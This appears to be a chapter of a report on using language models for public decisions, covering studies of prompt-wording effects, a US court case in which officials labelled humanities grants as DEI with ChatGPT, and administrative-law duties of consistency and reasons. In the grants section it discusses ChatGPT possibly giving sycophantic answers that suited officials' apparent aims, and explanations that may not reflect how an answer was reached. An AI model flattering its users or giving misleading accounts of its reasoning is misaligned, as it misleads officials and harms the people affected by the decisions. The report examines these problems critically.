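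The researchers also checked how well each ranking predicted caseworkers' decisions. For single adults, someone who received intensive housing support ranked above someone who did not about 69% of the time under the VI-SPDAT, 62% under Llama's rankings and 51% to 52% under DeepSeek's. Chance would give 50%. For families and young people, no ranking, including the official ones, did better than about 57%. Caseworkers can only offer housing that is available, so even an excellent ranking of need might predict their decisions poorly.

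*Street-Level AI* is good evidence against letting a small model rank households without explicit criteria. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of prompt wording. Its conclusion lists phrasing among the incidental factors that could change a judgement, but the ranking task used the same base prompt throughout. Answers in the first task may have been more consistent because the models were larger, the files were shorter or the method was different, and the study can't separate these explanations.

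### Thirty prompts for Danish asylum decisions

*LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions* (Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026) varied both the model and the prompt. Its dataset, RAB-Cred, contains 273 written decisions by the Danish Refugee Appeals Board. The models labelled these decisions according to whether the Board had assessed the applicant's credibility and, if so, whether it had believed the applicant. They did not decide any asylum claims. Researchers could use labels like these to look for bias across thousands of decisions.

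The 21 open models had between 3 and 35 billion parameters. The 30 prompts combined six levels of background information with five ways of asking. Some prompts gave no background, while others included definitions written by experts in refugee law. Some asked for the label directly, and others split the task into two questions or told the model to reason first.

The researchers measured performance with the macro F1 score, which gives all three labels equal weight. The score falls when a model misses cases that should have a label or applies the label to the wrong cases. On 70 development cases, the score of Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters varied by more than 54 percentage points between prompts, while that of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters varied little. Larger models didn't always achieve higher scores. Microsoft's phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored 90.5%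 with its best prompt, while the largest Qwen models reached 85% at most.

The 54-point difference is not a paraphrase effect, because a prompt that defines a credibility assessment gives the model information that a bare question leaves out, which should improve the answers. Splitting the task into two questions produced phi-4's best result but greatly reduced the Gemma models' performance. The attorney role in the contract experiment also moved models in opposite directions.

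For the final test, the researchers took the five best models with three good prompts each and gave them 200 new decisions. All 15 combinations labelled 144 of the decisions correctly (72%). On each of the other 56, at least one combination was wrong. Whenever more than a quarter of the combinations mislabelled a decision, at least one human expert had reported medium or low confidence in it. This fits the earlier explanation that labels change most easily in close cases.

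Humblot-Renaux and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt affected individual labels more than changing the model did. Their measure of how often a label switches between right and wrong was about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 for three models when the prompt changed, and 0.05 when the model changed. The comparison is narrow because it used one prompt that worked well for all three models. A prompt that suited only one of them would probably have widened the difference between models. The researchers also ran each combination only once, so some of the changes could be run-to-run variation, although their settings should have kept this small. The Qwen model was the least stable of the three, but its overall score was steady.

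Two human experts who labelled the 200 decisions separately agreed on 196 of them. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.97. The kappa between phi-4's answers under two different prompts was 0.91. But the experts had an advantage because they had written the definitions together and refined them until they agreed on every development case. Officials who have only read a guidance document might agree much less often.

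### Notes about families in Canada

A fixed prompt can also work better for some people than for others. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on notes from a large Canadian child-welfare agency. Each family had a plan with activities such as learning to control anger. The model judged whether a caseworker's note showed progress on an activity. One researcher labelled the same 6,031 notes by hand and consulted colleagues at the agency about ambiguous ones.

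The model and the researcher agreed less on longer cases. Kappa was 0.60 for families who were with the agency for up to 145 days, 0.40 for cases lasting 233 to 387 days and 0.47 for the longest cases. Where the researcher found no progress, the model found some in 26.5% of notes from the shortest cases and 47.0% of notes from the 233-to-387-day group. The notes were of similar length, so longer texts can't explain the decline. The longer cases more often involved courts, outside services and problems not anticipated in the plan.

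An agency that relied on these labels would therefore overestimate progress most often in complicated cases, even though it used the same wording for every family.

These figures measure agreement with a person, not repeatability. Moon and colleagues tried several prompt formats and kept the one that worked best, but they don't report how much the answers changed between formats. They attribute most errors to missing context. For example, the model didn't recognise that "Form 1" referred to a mental-health matter. Removing names from the notes to protect privacy also made it harder to tell which parent had done what, so the model might do better on the agency's original files.

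Some notes were difficult even for the agency's own staff. In one case, the plan required the agency to involve separated parents with a family mediator. The parents were often in conflict, and the caseworker reluctantly ended up arranging visits between them. Whether this counted as progress depended on how someone interpreted the plan and the caseworker's duties. The agency would have to decide that question first, because changing the prompt could not settle it.

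### What "basic life needs" means to a disability board

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have tested language models with repeated or reworded prompts on real tax or social-benefit files. The closest studies use invented cases. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), for example, compares eight models with a rules engine on eligibility rules, including two of the requirements for British citizenship. It reports informal trials of two or three prompt variants and a plan to compare variants systematically later.

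Polish disability boards are closer to a benefits office. They decide whether someone needs constant or long-term help because of a "significantly limited ability to live independently", and a positive decision can give a family access to important support. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) asked 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to make this decision for fictional people with conditions such as autism and ADHD.

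In some cases, the researchers changed the order of the information, either grouping a person's difficulties at the beginning or spreading them through the text. In others, they changed the photograph to show a happier or unhappier expression. Neither change had a statistically significant effect on the experts or the models. This is encouraging because the models were recent and the question came from a real procedure. However, the sample was small, the researchers acknowledge that the changes may have been too subtle, and they report no equivalence test.

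How people understood the rule made a clearer difference. Psychologists granted support in an average of 5.35 out of ten cases and physicians in 3.67, although both groups rated the functioning of the people in the cases similarly. Most psychologists counted emotional and social needs among the "basic life needs" in the regulations, while most physicians thought mainly of physical tasks such as eating and dressing. The models averaged 3.57 grants, and most defined the phrase as the physicians did.

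Wodziński and colleagues also found no link between ratings of functioning and decisions to grant support, which they interpret as inconsistency. This interpretation is less convincing because they compared the ratings with the number of grants each participant made. A participant could grant support only to the people they rated as most impaired and still make a typical number of grants.

The study shows why it would be difficult to call the models more or less accurate than officials. The models' decisions look normal compared with those of physicians but too strict compared with those of psychologists. An office would have to decide what "basic life needs" means before it could measure errors by either the models or the officials.

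### How consistent officials are

US immigration courts provide some of the best-known evidence of inconsistency between officials. Each court assigns cases to its judges at random, so if one judge grants asylum far more often than a colleague, differences in their cases are unlikely to explain it. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (Raman, Vera and Manna, 2022) summarises the research. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that female judges granted asylum 44% more often than male judges. Judges who had worked for an immigration law firm or a non-profit were also more likely to grant it. In 2016, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found similar variation between judges after accounting for the court and the type of case.

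Raman and her co-authors then used machine learning to analyse nearly six million immigration proceedings. They report that the political climate and differences between judges explain 58.5% of the variation in decisions, and conclude that these factors matter more than the merits of a case. The study doesn't support that conclusion, because it had no data on the merits and calculated its measures of political influence and consistency from the same decisions those measures were supposed to explain.

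For example, a case's "partisanship" score is the share of similar cases in a different political climate that had the opposite result. Suppose judges grant 10% of applications whichever party is in power. A refused case would score about 0.10, because 10% of the similar cases ended in a grant, and a granted case would score about 0.90. One could then infer the decision from the score almost perfectly, even though politics had no effect. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this kind of leakage, but it undermines their headline figure more than they suggest.

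They also report that judges agreed, on average, with 79% of the decisions other judges made in similar cases. Cases counted as similar if the applicants had the same nationality and the same court decided them within the same five-year period, so the applicants' claims could still be very different. Chance alone would produce nearly the same agreement, because judges granted 12.9% of applications overall, and two judges who each granted that share at random would agree about 78% of the time.

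The older comparisons between judges are much more persuasive than the 58.5% figure because cases were assigned randomly. They show that people's chances can depend substantially on who hears their case, but they don't provide a general rate of human inconsistency to compare with a model's flip rate. Clear rules seem to make people more consistent too. The Danish experts disagreed on only 2% of decisions after agreeing on detailed definitions, while the Polish professionals differed widely over a phrase they had to interpret themselves.

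### Does a model only have to beat the officials?

If officials are inconsistent, an office could reasonably argue that a language model doesn't need to be perfectly stable. A post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog notes the argument that AI could in principle reduce errors and unequal treatment in asylum decisions, where bias and arbitrariness are well documented. Suppose two caseworkers would disagree on 15 of 100 files like Ms Lind's, while the model would change its answer on five when someone rewords the question. If the office rejected the model over those five files, it would keep a system in which luck plays a larger role.

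This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but more consistent decisions are not always better. In the US data, the judges who agreed most with their colleagues tended to grant asylum least often, probably because judges easily agree when they refuse nearly everyone. A fair comparison would therefore need to measure whether decisions are right as well as stable.

Another objection is that a model can repeat the same mistake in every file. Suppose one caseworker in twenty wrongly believes that a hospital stay can never be good cause for a late application. If the office assigns files at random, it will wrongly refuse about 5% of the people who applied late because they were in hospital. If it uses a single model that makes the same mistake, it will refuse all of them. Officials can share mistakes too, especially when they follow the same faulty guidance, but they rarely all misread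 a rule in the same way.

*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) illustrates how such a bias could spread. It compares how people and two older GPT models choose between immigrants. In its estimates, speaking broken English counted against an immigrant by 0.33 for people and 1.87 for GPT-4. Some of this difference may arise because GPT-4 chose more consistently than people did, which can make every estimate larger. But that consistency would still put applicants with poor English at a greater disadvantage.

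A uniform mistake may be easier to find than mistakes scattered among hundreds of officials, and one change to the instructions could correct it for all future applicants. This only helps if the office checks the results by group and compares them with reliable decisions. Otherwise, a stable model could repeat its error for years.

A manager can also ask a caseworker why eleven days in hospital were not enough, and can retrain the caseworker or reassign the files if the answer is poor. Moon and colleagues describe how child-welfare workers discuss ambiguous cases with coworkers and supervisors. People don't always know or admit their real reasons, so questioning them is an imperfect safeguard. Questioning a model may achieve less, since the legal tests showed that the same model can produce a competent argument for either side.

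Many offices would give a model's output to an official instead of letting the model decide alone, as with the GPT-4 tool for summarising asylum cases described in Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026). Comparing a model with an unaided official then misses part of the effect, because the output can influence the official. In the earlier experiment with the St. Louis household profiles, seeing predictions from a conventional statistical model moved undecided participants towards households with better prospects. If a summary of Ms Lind's letter leaves out that she was too weak to read her post, every official who relies on the summary may overlook this too.

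The same problem can affect an appeal. A different official reviewing Ms Lind's refusal may well understand "good cause" differently, but a review by the same model may repeat the original error. Switching to another supplier might not help much either. The seven models in the Polish study came from five developers, yet only two of the models mentioned psychological or social needs when defining "basic life needs".

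## Court and press records of agencies that decided by prompt

In the tests described so far, researchers wrote the prompts and the answers affected no one. A lawsuit over the US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and philosophy, revealed a prompt that officials used on real grants.

In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. The Authors Guild, three scholarly associations and seven individual grantees sued, and a federal judge in New York ruled in their favour on 7 May 2026. McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) uses emails, spreadsheets and testimony to reconstruct how two officials chose the grants.

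### Who wrote the prompt

Under the usual procedure, expert panels and NEH staff assessed each application, a council made a recommendation, and the chairperson decided. The agency rarely terminated grants. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about twenty years, remembered only "a couple" of terminations, and the examples he recalled involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

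In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion", or DEI. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each grant's connection with DEI and related topics as high, medium, low or "not applicable". On 12 March, the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new body in the Executive Office of the President. Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh had experience of government, grant administration or judging humanities projects.

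Fox used ChatGPT to look for links to DEI in grants that the staff had marked "not applicable". He submitted each project's short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to respond "factually" in less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

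Fox copied the answers into spreadsheets under the heading "DEI Rationale" and used them when he drew up the lists of grants to cancel. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, received the lists without knowing that ChatGPT had written the reasons.

The exact prompt is slightly uncertain. In its list of the exhibits, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the plaintiffs, gives the prompt a final sentence that McMahon does not quote, which instructed ChatGPT not to use "this initiative" or "this description". Yet two of the answers in her opinion contain those phrases. One of them is also 178 characters long and ends with the hashtag "#DEI", though neither version of the prompt includes an instruction to add one. Either ChatGPT ignored some of its instructions or Fox used more than one version of the prompt. An official trying to repeat one of these decisions would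 need to know which of these happened.

### What "relate at all" allowed

The table paraphrases the reasons ChatGPT gave for connecting six projects with DEI.

| Project | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|
| Documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction | It covers an event that affected Black civil rights |
| Restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the period |
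| Digital copies of Boston Pops broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing cultural heritage promotes DEI |
| Whaling museum exhibition | It would create an inclusive experience |
| Edition of surviving Roman laws | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| History of how plastics companies influenced building codes | The industry persuaded city officials to favour plastics |

These answers rely on different ideas of DEI. In the Colfax answer, DEI covers any project about a racial minority, while in the Boston Pops answer it covers anything that gives people access to culture. To define DEI, Fox would have had to choose one meaning. He could, for example, have limited it to programmes that give preference to members of certain groups, which would probably have excluded all six projects.

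The words "at all" also set a very low threshold. Most humanities projects have some connection with culture, heritage or public access, so "Yes" may be a defensible answer about the Boston Pops. It would have been a strange answer if Fox had asked whether the project's main purpose was to promote diversity. The plastics answer is harder to defend under any wording, because only the hashtag in its explanation refers to DEI.

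The required order of the answer may have contributed to such explanations, because ChatGPT had to write "Yes" or "No" before any reasoning. After "Yes", the most natural continuation is a justification, even if there is little evidence to support it. The 120-character limit left almost no room to weigh the evidence, although ChatGPT exceeded it in the plastics answer.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to call grants DEI, which would be a form of the sycophancy discussed earlier. This is possible only if ChatGPT had access to the earlier requests, and her account does not establish whether Fox entered the descriptions in one conversation. ChatGPT also answered "No" to some descriptions, so it was not agreeing every time.

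The wording of the descriptions probably mattered too. The whaling museum's description referred to an "inclusive" visit, and ChatGPT repeated the word as its reason. A museum that called the same exhibition "welcoming" might have received a different answer. Grantees had reason to use such language because Congress had told the NEH to give "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. Words that suited the agency's original criteria could therefore count against a project under Fox's question.

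People who knew the grants also disagreed about what DEI meant. McDonald testified that he did not think the Colfax documentary involved DEI. Fox agreed with ChatGPT that it did, because "It's focused on a singular race." The physicians and psychologists in the Polish disability study similarly disagreed about "basic life needs". Asking ChatGPT the same question about every grant let Fox build the lists without settling which official was right.

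These explanations are inferences from the answers. McMahon describes no test in which anyone resubmitted the descriptions, with either a different prompt or the same one. Her opinion therefore gives no flip rate, and there is no way to tell how many of the strange answers came from the wording rather than from chance or ordinary error.

Removing "at all" would not measure a paraphrase effect either, because it would raise the threshold, and some answers should then change. A better test would compare the original with "Is the following connected to DEI in any way?", which keeps the low threshold, and would include repeat runs of the identical prompt as a baseline. Even then, the results might not apply to the 2025 answers, since McMahon does not identify the version of ChatGPT that Fox used.

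### How many grants depended on the answers

Several totals appear in the case, and they count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,295 | Grants on a list titled "Biden Grants" that Cavanaugh sent to McDonald on 12 March |
| 1,162 | Descriptions that Fox submitted to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Cancelled grants that the officials had labelled as DEI |
| About 1,477 | Grants on the "to cancel" lists |
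| About 40 | Grants from the Biden years that survived |

McMahon locates the descriptions in rows 2 to 1163 of a spreadsheet, which makes 1,162, the number ACLS also gives. Dividing 1,057 by 1,162 (91%) does not show how often ChatGPT said "Yes", because McMahon explains that the final lists combined its answers with the staff's ratings. She nevertheless writes as though Fox's process produced all 1,057 labels. According to ACLS, Fox labelled every grant that the staff had flagged as DEI, whatever its rating.

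A separate statement by ACLS (2026) is less precise on two points. It says ChatGPT judged project titles, but elsewhere it refers to descriptions, which are what the exhibits contain. It also says the ChatGPT list replaced the staff's list, whereas McMahon found that the officials had combined them. Her account is safer to rely on because both sides could contest the evidence behind it.

A "No" gave a grant little protection. About 97% of the grants on the two final lists were on the "to cancel" side, including several hundred with no DEI label. On 1 April, McDonald asked Fox to spare any project whose "DEI Rationale" made clear that it had no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep, so a "Yes" ruled out keeping the grant.

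A different prompt might have changed hundreds of labels without saving many grants, because the officials' determination to cancel nearly everything mattered more than anything ChatGPT wrote. In the experiments, the model's answer is the decision, but when an agency treats the answer as one step in a longer process, the flip rate can be much higher for answers than for outcomes.

### How the prompt became public

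The grantees could not have learned about the prompt from their termination letters. The letter McMahon reproduces gives general reasons, such as the president's agenda and the agency's changed priorities, and mentions neither DEI nor ChatGPT. It also says the grantee materially failed to comply with the grant agreement, although officials had not checked whether individual grantees complied. Fox sent the letters under McDonald's name, from an address outside the NEH's usual email system.

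The government first gave the court 27 documents, which it presented as the complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned keyword searches or generative AI. McMahon ordered a fuller search, and the government then produced about 3,700 more documents. The lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath in January 2026. Without the lawsuit, the grantees would probably never have seen the prompt or the answers.

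This makes the case unusually good evidence of what one agency did, down to the spreadsheet cells, but poor evidence of how agencies generally use language models. People are more likely to sue over a large, hasty cancellation than over routine work, and an agency that nobody sues may never have to disclose its prompts.

The quoted answers aren't a random sample, either. McMahon chose some of them to illustrate how incoherent the labels could be, so readers can't use them to estimate ChatGPT's error rate. But she also reports that in hundreds of answers, ChatGPT's explanation showed that it had applied the label solely because the project involved a particular race, gender or other protected trait.

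### Why the government lost

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds, the simplest of which was lack of authority. Congress gave the NEH's chairperson the power to award grants and deal with grantees who failed to comply, and it gave DOGE no power over either. The government argued that McDonald had made the final decision. But in his email of 1 April, McDonald told Fox that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding", and McMahon found that the officials had treated the decision as theirs.

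The cancellations also violated the right to free speech. McMahon held that NEH grants support the grantees' own expression, so officials could not cancel them out of dislike for views they associated with DEI. For similar reasons, officials could not cancel grants because of a perceived association with the Biden administration. A government can still choose its own messages, and a new administration can set lawful priorities for future grants.

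The remaining ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified unequal treatment by the government. US courts rarely allow officials to classify people by race, and they closely examine classifications by religion or sex. Fox had searched the descriptions for terms such as "Tribal", "Immigrant" and "Gay" before using ChatGPT, and many of ChatGPT's reasons depended on similar characteristics. The government said it was pursuing merit and reducing waste. McMahon replied that a project's connection with a particular race or religion is not a measure of merit or waste.

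The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination in the labels. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could identify a grant that he had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT's reason, and he defended several of the labels in his testimony. McMahon concluded that when the government adopts a model's classifications in its official actions, they become the government's own.

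Having an official check each answer might not have changed the result. A careful reviewer might have removed the labels from the Boston Pops and the whaling museum, but would still have been applying a criterion that McMahon found unlawful. A precise definition of DEI would have had the same limitation, and while it could have made the answers more consistent, it could also have made the viewpoint discrimination even easier to prove.

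The ruling did not depend on whether ChatGPT was accurate or consistent. McMahon states that the coherence of the labels did not matter, because the officials had used them to single out disfavoured ideas. She also compares two projects about veterans. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences and "No" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read literature about war. The descriptions differed in content as well as wording, so the pair does not clearly show unequal treatment of similar cases. McMahon uses it as evidence of a distinction based on race, which would have failed the same test even if the model had made it every time.

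McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same grounds, but did not order it to pay the money immediately. The plaintiffs had also claimed that cancelling the grants without considering each one was "arbitrary and capricious", a ground for overturning a decision under the US Administrative Procedure Act. An objection to unstable or badly worded prompts would fit most naturally under that claim. She did not decide the claim because the plaintiffs had already won the same relief on other grounds and it was unclear whether her court had the power to hear it.

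## What administrative law requires of such decisions

The judge in the humanities-grants case did not have to decide whether an unstable or badly worded prompt makes a decision unlawful. The question would matter to Ms Lind if the office refused to backdate her benefit but the model would have granted it under an equivalent wording of the prompt. The main laws on official decisions don't mention prompts, so her lawyer would have to rely on general duties, which help much more in some countries than in others.

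### Equal treatment

UK law offers less protection here than people might expect. The UK Supreme Court's *R (Gallaher Group Ltd) v The Competition and Markets Authority* (2018) arose from an investigation into tobacco price-fixing. Several companies had settled with the Office of Fair Trading in return for lower penalties. The office assured one of them, TMR, that it would benefit if other companies won an appeal, but didn't tell the others that had settled. When six companies won their appeals, the office paid TMR the amount of its penalty, about £2.7 million, but refused to do the same for Gallaher and Somerfield, which had also settled.

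The Court of Appeal called this a plain breach of the principle of equal treatment, but the Supreme Court reversed its ruling. Lord Carnwath, with whom the other judges agreed, held that domestic law does not recognise equal treatment as a distinct principle of administrative law. Consistency is "generally desirable", but a court will usually intervene only if the inconsistency makes the decision irrational or breaks a promise. An unfair result is not a separate ground of review either. The office had a rational basis for treating TMR differently, because TMR had relied on an assurance and might have won permission to appeal late.

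Irrationality can still be a useful ground. Lord Carnwath cites a wage order that let farmers pay some harvest workers less than the standard minimum, unless the crop was mushrooms. The mushroom growers challenged the exception and won because nobody could justify it. A refusal that depended on whether the file said "11 days in hospital" or "87 days out" would be just as hard to justify. Ms Lind would first have to prove that the wording changed the decision, though, whereas the growers could read the exception in the order.

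She also couldn't demand a benefit just because someone else had received it by mistake. In an earlier case that Lord Carnwath quotes, Lord Bingham said that an official need not follow a previous decision he considers wrong. If a lucky phrasing led the office to backdate a neighbour's claim against the rules, the office would not have to repeat the error for her.

A written policy gives an applicant a stronger case. In the UK Supreme Court's *Mandalia v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015), a man from India had applied to extend his visa. According to the law firm Gowling WLG's *The importance of adhering to policy*, the immigration agency had instructed caseworkers to contact an applicant if bank statements were missing from a series. The agency refused his application without asking him for the missing statements. Public Law for Everyone's *Mandalia v Home Secretary* (2015)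 explains that the refusal was unlawful because the agency had not applied its own policy to him.

Courts used to base this right on legitimate expectation, a doctrine that protects people entitled to expect an authority to keep a promise or follow a practice. That basis was awkward for applicants like Mr Mandalia, who hadn't known about the instruction when the agency decided his case. The right no longer depends on that doctrine. If Ms Lind's office had guidance that a hospital stay of more than a week is good cause, and a reworded prompt caused the model not to apply it, she could complain that the office hadn't followed its policy, without having to show that it had treated another applicant better.

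EU law recognises equal treatment as a general principle. Authorities may not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without an objective justification. The principle binds national offices when they apply EU law, so national law would mainly govern a purely national housing benefit.

In the United States, the "arbitrary and capricious" test of the Administrative Procedure Act also covers unequal treatment. In *Independent Petroleum Association of America v. Babbitt* (1996), a federal appeals court held that an agency must treat similar cases similarly unless it can give a legitimate reason for the difference. A difference in how caseworkers phrased the question would not be a legitimate reason. State and city offices are generally subject to state law instead of this Act.

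### Reasons for the decision

The leading US case on the reasons agencies must give for their decisions is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had withdrawn a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, and the Supreme Court found that it had not justified the change. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Its decision is also arbitrary if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.

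Some lawyers think this standard will be difficult to meet with AI. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, describes agencies that use AI to sort public comments on proposed rules. Former officials warn that courts could overturn the results, because the Act requires reasoned decision-making and people generally can't understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. Using an opaque tool doesn't automatically leave a decision unexplained, since an official who has read the comments or the benefit file can give reasons that don't depend on the tool. The risk is greatest when the tool's output is the only basis for the decision.

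In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits basing decisions with serious effects solely on automated processing. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain suitable safeguards. When a decision is made this way, Article 15 entitles the person affected to meaningful information about the logic involved.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this information must include. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". The information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

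The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from giving this explanation. If the real assessment differed from what the company had told her, the company also had to explain the difference. If it claimed trade secrets, it had to give the protected information to the authority or court, which would decide how much she could see.

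The Court suggested that in a case like this it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), repeats this suggestion. Ms Lind's office might write that the system would have recommended backdating if she had spent thirty days in hospital instead of eleven. The office could test this statement by changing the number of days and running the file again.

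With a language model, the statement may be true for only one phrasing of the question. If thirty days leads to "backdate" under one wording and "refuse" under an equivalent one, the explanation would give Ms Lind a false impression of how the system works. The Court discussed changes in a person's data, not in an office's phrasing, so it is unclear whether the office would have to disclose the effect of wording. But "actually applied" sets a demanding standard, and an office that knew about the problem would struggle to justify not disclosing it.

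Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the Court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still cover a decision that a caseworker signs if caseworkers almost always follow the model, though SCHUFA did not concern a public office's own staff.

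The Dutch data protection authority is working on more detailed rules. Its draft of 21 April 2026 covers the content, timing and presentation of explanations for fully automated decisions, according to *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

Canada's federal rules avoid the dispute about "solely" because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement. Under the 2023 version, which the Treasury Board amended in June 2025, departments rate each system from level I, for decisions with little or no impact, to level IV, for decisions with very serious and irreversible effects. At level I, a department can publish a general explanation of common results, but at higher levels it must explain the decision to anyone it refuses a benefit.

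### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Suppose the model refuses Ms Lind's request for backdating because she was at home for 87 days and could have applied then. Asked an equivalent question, it grants the request because a serious illness can disrupt someone's affairs long after they leave hospital. Both reasons are relevant and well written. In the tests on split appeals, a legal expert likewise found no unsound analysis in pairs of opposite answers from the same model.

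If only the wording changed, neither set of reasons can be the full explanation, because neither mentions the wording. The reasons may still have influenced the decision. When a model writes its reasoning first, it generates the answer with that text as part of its input. The wording may have changed which considerations the model wrote down, and those considerations may then have led to the decision. The stated reasons would then be part of the cause, but they would not explain why the model emphasised them.

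When a model has to answer before explaining, as in the prompt about humanities grants, the explanation can't have caused the answer. It might still accurately describe how the model reached the answer, but an office can't assume so. The office can partly check the explanation by removing the fact that supposedly decided the case. If the model cites a hospital stay as the reason for backdating but still answers "backdate" when the file contains no hospital stay, the explanation is doubtful.

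People also find reasons for decisions they have already made. US courts rarely question officials about their private thinking, but they will reject an explanation that the evidence shows is false. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court refused to accept the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it appeared contrived. An official who passes on a model's explanation in good faith isn't inventing a pretext, but if the model can justify either result equally well, its explanation gives a reviewer little evidence that the result is right.

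The model's internal process matters less if the caseworker reads Ms Lind's letter, applies the regulation and agrees with the model's reasons, because those reasons are then her own. If she copies them without checking the file, the office has a plausible text, but nobody decided the case for the reasons it gives.

The post on Verfassungsblog about asylum decisions suggests showing officials an explanation for each possible outcome to make them think harder. This would be particularly useful with a language model because the caseworker would see that it can produce equally fluent arguments for "refuse" and "backdate". But it could backfire if she chose whichever argument was better written.

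### A record that a reviewer can check

US courts normally review a federal agency's decision using the administrative record, the documents the agency had before it. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, shows how software can limit what this record contains. Examiners who make the first decision on a disability claim must use a program called eCAT, which takes them through screens and produces the official explanation. If the program omits a permissible line of reasoning, that reasoning won't appear in the record, and a judge can't tell whether the examiner rejected it or never had the chance to consider it.

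A language model can leave similar gaps when it summarises a letter. eCAT presents every examiner with the same screens, so someone who studies the program can find its gaps, but a model's omissions may vary with the wording of each letter.

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, AI systems classified as high-risk must be able to record events automatically, so that providers and users can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. For benefit systems, the article doesn't specify that the log must contain the full prompt or the exact model version. An office's log could therefore satisfy a narrow reading of the article without containing enough information to repeat a decision.

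Canada's 2023 directive is stricter in one respect. Departments must document automated decisions, and if they use proprietary software, they must receive and keep every released version of its components. The government must also retain the right to test the system for an audit or court case. These rules suit a program installed on an office's own computers, but suppliers of commercial language models usually keep the model on their own servers and eventually shut old versions down. If such a model counts as a software component, a department that rents it would find it very hard to obtain and keep every version.

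### A fair hearing

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stopped their payments. Recipients must receive notice of the reasons and be able to present their case in person and question witnesses against them. The decision must rest only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing.

The Court found written statements inadequate because most recipients lacked the education to write effectively and could not get professional help. Recipients also can't adapt a written statement to what the decision-maker seems to find important. These concerns apply directly to a model that reads a letter and returns an answer. If wording affects the answer, someone who writes badly may lose for a reason unrelated to her case. In a conversation, a caseworker could ask Ms Lind why she didn't apply after leaving hospital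 and learn about her condition at home.

*Goldberg* would not cover Ms Lind directly, because it concerned people who were already receiving benefits. The Supreme Court also limited its reach in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which allowed the government to stop disability payments before a full hearing. Courts now weigh the person's interest against the government's and consider the risk of error and how far extra safeguards would reduce it. Evidence from reworded prompts could help show that risk. If a question has two possible answers and only one is lawful, a 12% flip rate means the two wordings together produced at least 12 wrong answers for every 100 files.

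In the UK, procedural unfairness is a well-established ground of judicial review, unlike unfairness in the result. Suppose a model asked some applicants for missing evidence but recommended refusing others, depending on how they phrased their letters. Those refused could argue that the office denied them a fair chance to present their case. If the office's policy was to ask for missing evidence, they could also rely on *Mandalia*.

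Article 22 of the GDPR gives people who face certain automated decisions based on contracts or consent the right to human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the result. When a law authorises the automation, as is likely for a benefits office, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Sending an objection back to the same model would not count as human intervention.

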